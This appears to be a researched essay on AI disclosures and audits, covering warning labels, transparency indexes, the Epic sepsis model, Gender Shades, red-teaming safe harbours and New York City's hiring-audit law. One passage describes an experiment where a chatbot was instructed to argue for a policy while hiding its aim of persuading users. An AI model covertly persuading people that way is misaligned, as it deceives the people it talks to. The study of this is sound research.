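In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback under ChatGPT's name argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent notice with ChatGPT's own wording: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

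This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The students rarely took the advice anyway, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The data are also consistent with the warning doing anything from roughly halving the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than doubling them. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial could not show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice.

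*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two-sentence notice on misleading text. Some of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article for trickle-down economics, written with ChatGPT, and one group saw the notice after the article. It had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how far they adopted the article's claims. A longer passage about why AI makes errors lowered trust in AI generally, but people who read it relied on the article just as much. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims reduced people's reliance on it.

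*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tests whether warnings fail because people don't read them. Some of its 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing a paragraph that AI had written for them, and again before choosing between versions. Some warnings were specific, such as that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a warning edited the AI's text no more often than those who didn't, and were just as likely to prefer it to their own. Direct instructions may not work much better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice improved performance in only one of four experiments.

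The main contrary evidence comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

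A useful warning should make people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. To measure this, Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell the two apart. On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed good advice 66 percent of the time and bad advice 56 percent, a ratio of 1.17. With the reminder, the rates were 71 and 44 percent, a ratio of 1.62.

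A fixed warning can therefore help, at least once. But the result comes from two questions, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Their participants saw the reminder at most four times, while a regular ChatGPT user may see the same line thousands of times. A general notice seems to have a small effect at best, though nobody has ruled out that it helps new users.

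### Doubt expressed in the answer

A notice at the foot of the screen is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user decide which answer to check. A model can instead express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

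These expressions of doubt help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If they appeared at random, they would be no better than the footer, and a model whose wrong answers sound confident could be worse. Users can't easily tell whether a chatbot's expressions of doubt match its errors, because that has to be measured over many answers.

The form of a disclosure also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares ways of displaying a model's uncertainty and reports that people agreed with the AI more when the display marked individual words or word fragments. When it marked the relations asserted in an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

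Links to sources seem more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which sources made participants less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. Readers can check an answer against its source, whereas an explanation may just make the answer more convincing.

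In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, although few studies have tested them. The reviewers also note that most experiments record whether people followed the advice, but rarely whether they tried to check it.

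### What developers tell experts

Developers use system cards to publish some of the information about where a model fails and how often, but few ordinary users read them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

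Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and added companies, including the two with the lowest scores. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but it did not in 2025.

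Companies disclose more about their evaluations than about their training data, but outsiders can make little use of the information. Wan and colleagues found that developers often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators assess a model before release, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. This last omission is serious because a model that saw the questions during training may score well by recalling the answers.

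Disclosure is even more limited for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but much less about safety. A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 widely used agents. For 25, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23, there was no information about third-party testing.

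Both indexes measure what companies disclose, so they can't show how safe a system is. A company could get a high score by fully describing a dangerous model. A low score may reflect little effort to report, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the Foundation Model index scored considerably higher. Customers and regulators who rely on public documents can't tell whether an agent with no published outside test was tested privately or not at all.

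### The argument against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, have argued for years that requiring companies to disclose more fails as a remedy almost everywhere, from mortgages to medical consent. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that disclosure requires three groups to do their part, and that usually none does. Lawmakers should require disclosure only where it helps, but they overuse it because it costs the government little and offends few people. Companies should explain things clearly, but they have more reason to comply as cheaply as they can. The public should read disclosures, understand them and use them to make better decisions, but most people lack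 both the time and the expertise, and each new notice competes with all the others. Disclosure rules do harm when they replace rules that would have worked. A later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015), urges policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label in Britain a few days before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, such as a campaign might use. The conversation moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone who saw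 the label remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

The same experiment provides one of the better replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. People also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. This disclosure was short, arrived just before the conversation, and told people something they could not have known. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices, but it is much larger than any effect found in the studies of general warnings.

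*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. The care label in a shirt is an everyday example, because it answers one question when someone needs the answer. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2014 book, Bubb treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

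The argument also depends heavily on who reads the disclosure. A patient won't read a hundred-page system card, but a hospital's purchasing department might, and so might a journalist, an insurer or a rival's engineers. If a few of these readers find a problem and publicise it, everyone else benefits without reading the card. This seems to be the strongest defence of system cards, though it only works if expert readers can tell whether the contents are true.

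### What a reader can't check

Disclosure works well for putting companies' claims on record. Companies publish information in roughly comparable form, so researchers can rank them. The record also goes back several years, which lets researchers notice when a company stops reporting something. They can do both without the company's permission or access to its models.

Even an expert usually can't repeat a company's tests or see the results it left out of its system card. Outside reviewers with internal access have begun to check some developers' risk reports for such omissions, but most system cards aren't reviewed this way.

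An accurate score can also mislead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial, compares models working alone with members of the public using the same models. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. A system card that reported the 94.9 percent figure would be truthful, but a patient who relied on it would badly overestimate how much the model would help. The paper recommends testing with real users before release.

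The more useful a disclosure is, the more it matters whether it is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr knew that their notice described the chatbot's real instructions because they had set up the chatbot themselves. A voter who sees a similar notice from a political campaign has to trust the campaign, and a campaign that hides its aims from voters may well lie in the notice too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

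## Outside tests of products on sale: sepsis prediction and face recognition

Anyone who can use a product can test some of its maker's claims without the maker's help. Researchers did this in two well-known audits, one in 2018 of software that labels faces as male or female, and one in 2021 of a formula that warns hospital staff about sepsis. Both systems are much simpler than today's chatbots, but researchers also tested the companies' later versions, so the audits offer some evidence on whether a product improves after outsiders expose its errors.

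### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

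Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their hospital was an Epic customer, so they had both the model's scores and the patients' records. They compared the two for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (about 7 percent) involved sepsis. This was a second-party check, but the researchers were independent of Epic and published their findings.

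Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documentation and related studies had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, which means the model ranked about 37 in 100 such pairs wrongly, compared with the 17 to 24 implied by Epic's figures.

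### Why only one alert in eight was right

A nurse can't work out from the AUC how often an alert will be correct, because that depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 33 percent of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alert in 83 percent of the stays without sepsis (its specificity).

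In 1,000 typical stays at this hospital, about 66 involve sepsis and 934 do not. The model raises an alert for 33 percent of the 66, which is 22 correct alerts, and for 17 percent of the 934, which is 159 false alarms. Only 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12 percent, are correct. In the study itself, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, also 12 percent, involved sepsis.

Much of the problem is that sepsis is rare. If half of all stays involved sepsis, 66 percent of alerts from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct. Rarity can also make a model look better than it is. When Epic's model raised no alert, the patient did not have sepsis 95 percent of the time, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right in 93 percent of stays.

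The model missed 1,709 cases. Clinicians had already spotted many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of its correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

### Epic's reply

In its defence, Epic said in a statement that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The researchers had presented the same patients as only 7 percent of sepsis cases. Both descriptions are accurate, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183, which might be worth it if a check takes one minute but probably not if it takes thirty.

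Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan, Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics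 as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of an infection. Epic's figures may therefore have been correct without showing what the hospital most needed to know, which was whether the software would alert staff to cases they didn't already suspect.

Epic denied that the model was secret and told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see its full formula and accuracy measurements. This openness probably helped hospitals that had their own data scientists, but it didn't help patients or researchers elsewhere.

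Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston.

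### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Epic says it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan audit appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. If so, the audit's publication did not prompt the work, though it may have influenced how Epic finished it. Epic may also have heard complaints from customers earlier.

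The new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results were consistent with the vendor's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, which two Epic employees had given the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting. The original model's AUC for the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.63 from 2021 because that study used different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

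Most alerts are still false. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold required ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet. This excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases from the test, and the model could not provide a reliable warning for those patients.

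The definition of sepsis matters for the new version as well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran this version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals while hiding the scores from clinicians. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. The AUC also depended on which patients they included. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of these patients are fairly easy to tell from someone with sepsis. The higher figure could easily mislead a hospital that wanted the model for its wards.

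Independent tests can also help a vendor. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The review found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below Epic's figures. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its older models, and cited the 2026 validation at four health systems as independent evidence for its new model.

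But hospitals have been slow to switch. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. The audit did not oblige Epic to withdraw the old model or any hospital to turn it off. These studies measure how well the new version predicts sepsis, not whether it saves lives, which also depends on someone acting on the prediction in time.

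### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. This task differs from face recognition in the strict sense, which identifies a particular person. The researchers had only black-box access, so they sent in photographs and compared the services' labels with the correct ones.

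None of the companies' documentation reported how the service performed on existing tests of this task. Microsoft wrote that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. Neither gave an error rate, either overall or for each group of faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that about 80 to 86 percent of the people in them had lighter skin. They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 the three services labelled between 88 and 94 percent of the portraits correctly.

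The error rates behind these averages differed greatly by skin tone and gender. The rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 percent with Microsoft, 34.5 percent with Face++ and 34.7 percent with IBM. The rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1 percent with all three. In the same order, the rates were 6, 0.7 and 12 percent for darker-skinned men, and 1.7, 6 and 7.1 percent for lighter-skinned women.

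Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the pattern. Those portraits were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the audit was not fully independent of one of the companies it tested. This probably matters less than it would in an audit based on confidential access, because the paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the test.

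### What happened after publication

In December 2017, before publishing, the researchers sent the three companies a copy of the paper that did not name them. In February 2018, The New York Times reported the results and named the companies. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows error rates, in percent, for the groups on which the software generally did worst and best.

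| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |

All three companies named in the 2018 audit had improved, by far the most for darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had error rates for that group similar to those of the named companies before the audit. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. This suggests that the audit had an effect, since three companies are unlikely to have fixed the same fault within seven months for unrelated reasons.

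It is not proof, mainly because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Both may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose them at random, but picked Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. With only five companies, other differences between them could account for the gap. A stronger design would have tested all five in 2017, chosen at random which to name, and tested them all again.

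Even if the audit caused the improvement, publicity may not have been the main reason. The companies also learned which faces their software got wrong, and they might have fixed those errors even if the results had stayed private. IBM's new version came out only two weeks after the Times article, so IBM had probably begun work before then. But the companies knew the results would be published, and the threat of bad press may have motivated them as much as the coverage itself.

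The improvement in the table may also be narrower than it appears. Raji and Buolamwini did not give the companies their collection of portraits, but anyone could reconstruct it from the paper, and a company could have adjusted its software to suit those faces. A company could also have fixed its male and female labels and still be selling software that confused one person with another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

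IBM's response shows why a repeat test matters. The company said its new version had an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, while the researchers had counted every answer.

IBM also built a new collection of faces to make its software work better for more people. It took the photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. An audit that measures only error rates won't detect a new harm of this kind.

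In June 2020, amid mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law on the technology. The protests were probably the more immediate cause of these decisions, though campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then.

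### The risks of testing without permission

The sepsis researchers had data from their own hospital, and the Gender Shades team used the services much as any software developer would. Other outside testers take greater risks. If a company's terms of use forbid the test, the company can close the tester's account or sue. In the United States, a tester may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

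These risks are greater with chatbots. To test whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which the company's terms usually prohibit. The company may be unable to tell the researcher from a criminal, or may have little desire to if the researcher is about to publish something embarrassing.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies had access programmes for researchers but did not always answer applications. Researchers could either wait, or break the rules and risk losing their accounts.

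*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), the study behind that finding, proposes two voluntary promises. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for doing so. Researchers need both because a company can end a project without suing, simply by cutting off access.

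Longpre and colleagues say that a company must not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. This seems right, since a company could otherwise withdraw the protection whenever it disliked a result. In return, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* would require researchers to protect users' privacy and avoid causing harm. The proposal covers only those who follow these rules, so a company worried about people with bad intentions posing as researchers could still act against anyone who broke them.

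### Adoption by 2026

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the paper that made the proposal, reports that OpenAI read a draft and then extended its existing safe harbour to research on "model vulnerability" and to academic research on model safety.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. It builds on the company's 2022 safe harbour for ordinary security research, which many organisations have adopted, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is unclear how many leading AI developers have adopted the new one. HackerOne has a commercial interest in persuading companies to invite more testing, though this doesn't make the terms worse for researchers.

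Governments have done more for researchers who look for security flaws than for those who test AI systems for bias or dangerous answers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop seeking criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's report on HackerOne's framework. This policy binds prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It's also doubtful whether a test for bias, like Gender Shades, counts as security research.

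Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. European law gives some researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, but this is different from permission to test a model. A safe harbour protects outsiders who use the access they already have, but does not entitle them to more.

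## New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City requires audits of the software that employers use to screen job applicants, whereas researchers tested the sepsis model and the face recognition services on their own initiative. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and few have published an audit.

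### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. It applies only to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law can cover a program that ranks CVs even if a person makes the final choice, but it doesn't cover spam filters or spreadsheets.

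The law's scope depends on the meaning of "substantially assist." The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who gives equal weight to a tool's score and an interview is therefore not covered, but would be if it gave the score slightly more weight.

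An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use it, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them.

The employer must then post a summary on its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

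The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they add that the law is unclear on whether violations multiply with the number of tools, applicants or job postings.

### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor divides this by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

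impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, meaning women advanced 60 percent as often as men. If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

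Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example in the department's rule shows why the combinations matter. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for women as a whole is 0.82. But only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

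The same example shows how unstable these figures can be. It includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. One more high score would have raised the ratio to 1. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but these four women make up 2.4 percent of the 168 people in the example. The rule doesn't require a margin of error, so a reader may mistake a difference of one person for serious bias, or miss real bias.

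A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because the applicants in one group may be better qualified for that job. A tool can get a high ratio without working, since a program that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit of bias must also consider whether the scores are valid, meaning roughly whether they measure what they are supposed to. The city did not add validity to the required calculations. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

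### A number without a pass mark

American employment regulators use the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may prompt an investigation. The ratio of 0.6 in the example above is well below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6, or even 0.1, has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results.

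The text of the law requires only that an audit has taken place, which is weaker than early press coverage suggested. When the council passed the bill, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that it would ban hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate.

A bad result can still matter under other laws. Federal, state and city law all prohibit discrimination in hiring, and Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue. A published ratio of 0.6 might help a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues note that discrimination suits can cost far more than the maximum fine for ignoring the audit law. An employer who expects a bad result may therefore find it cheaper not to order an audit, or not to publish one.

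### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these figures reflect widespread violations. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt because its managers give more weight to other factors. Both can be lawful. The employer may also never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have seen its audit results and decided to hide them. Some employers may have posted the documents where the students didn't find them, or sent the notices by email, which the law allows.

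Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Whether it covers an employer depends on how its staff use the software, which outsiders can't see. The city also has no central register of audits, and an employer who claims an exemption doesn't have to tell anyone.

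Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Vendors may have adjusted their tools to reach that figure, or the tools may never have been very biased. But employers with worse results had the most reason not to publish them, so the published audits don't show how biased hiring tools in New York generally are. Gender Shades avoided this problem by choosing which products to test and publishing the results whether or not the companies liked them.

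### The auditors' view

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

The law causes some of this difficulty. It makes employers responsible for getting an audit because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software or training data. In one of the department's examples, the vendor gives the auditor records it has collected from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of this pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.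 The employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs, so the pooled ratio could be 0.9 while the ratio at one company is much lower.

Auditors also may not guess the race or sex of applicants who didn't state it. They must leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were. An employer may limit the data to one period or region if the audit explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

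The other main complaint was about the law's scope. According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The department, by contrast, said that it changed the definition in the second draft to ensure "greater focus" and later broadened what counts as machine learning. The final definition still excludes a scoring formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person chose them to discriminate.

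In nine of the interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target, but one they had to address because their clients cared about it. The law set no pass mark, but clients had in effect made the rule one. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Auditors have a commercial interest in a law that covers more tools, so we might discount their complaints about its scope a little. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published audits declined to take part. But Wright and colleagues, who did not rely on auditors' accounts, reached a similar conclusion about scope from the text of the law and the lack of published audits.

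### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and reviewed its records of complaints. They also called 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools.

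Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not investigated why.

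The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies with published audits. They found at least 17 possible violations, where the department had found one problem. The possible violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

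The gap between 1 and 17 is strong evidence that the department's checks were superficial, though the 17 were only possible violations and some may turn out to be harmless. The 17 also don't show how common violations are, because all 32 companies checked had published something, and employers that had published nothing were left out.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because an agency that waits for complaints will rarely find violations that applicants can't see. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare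 or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

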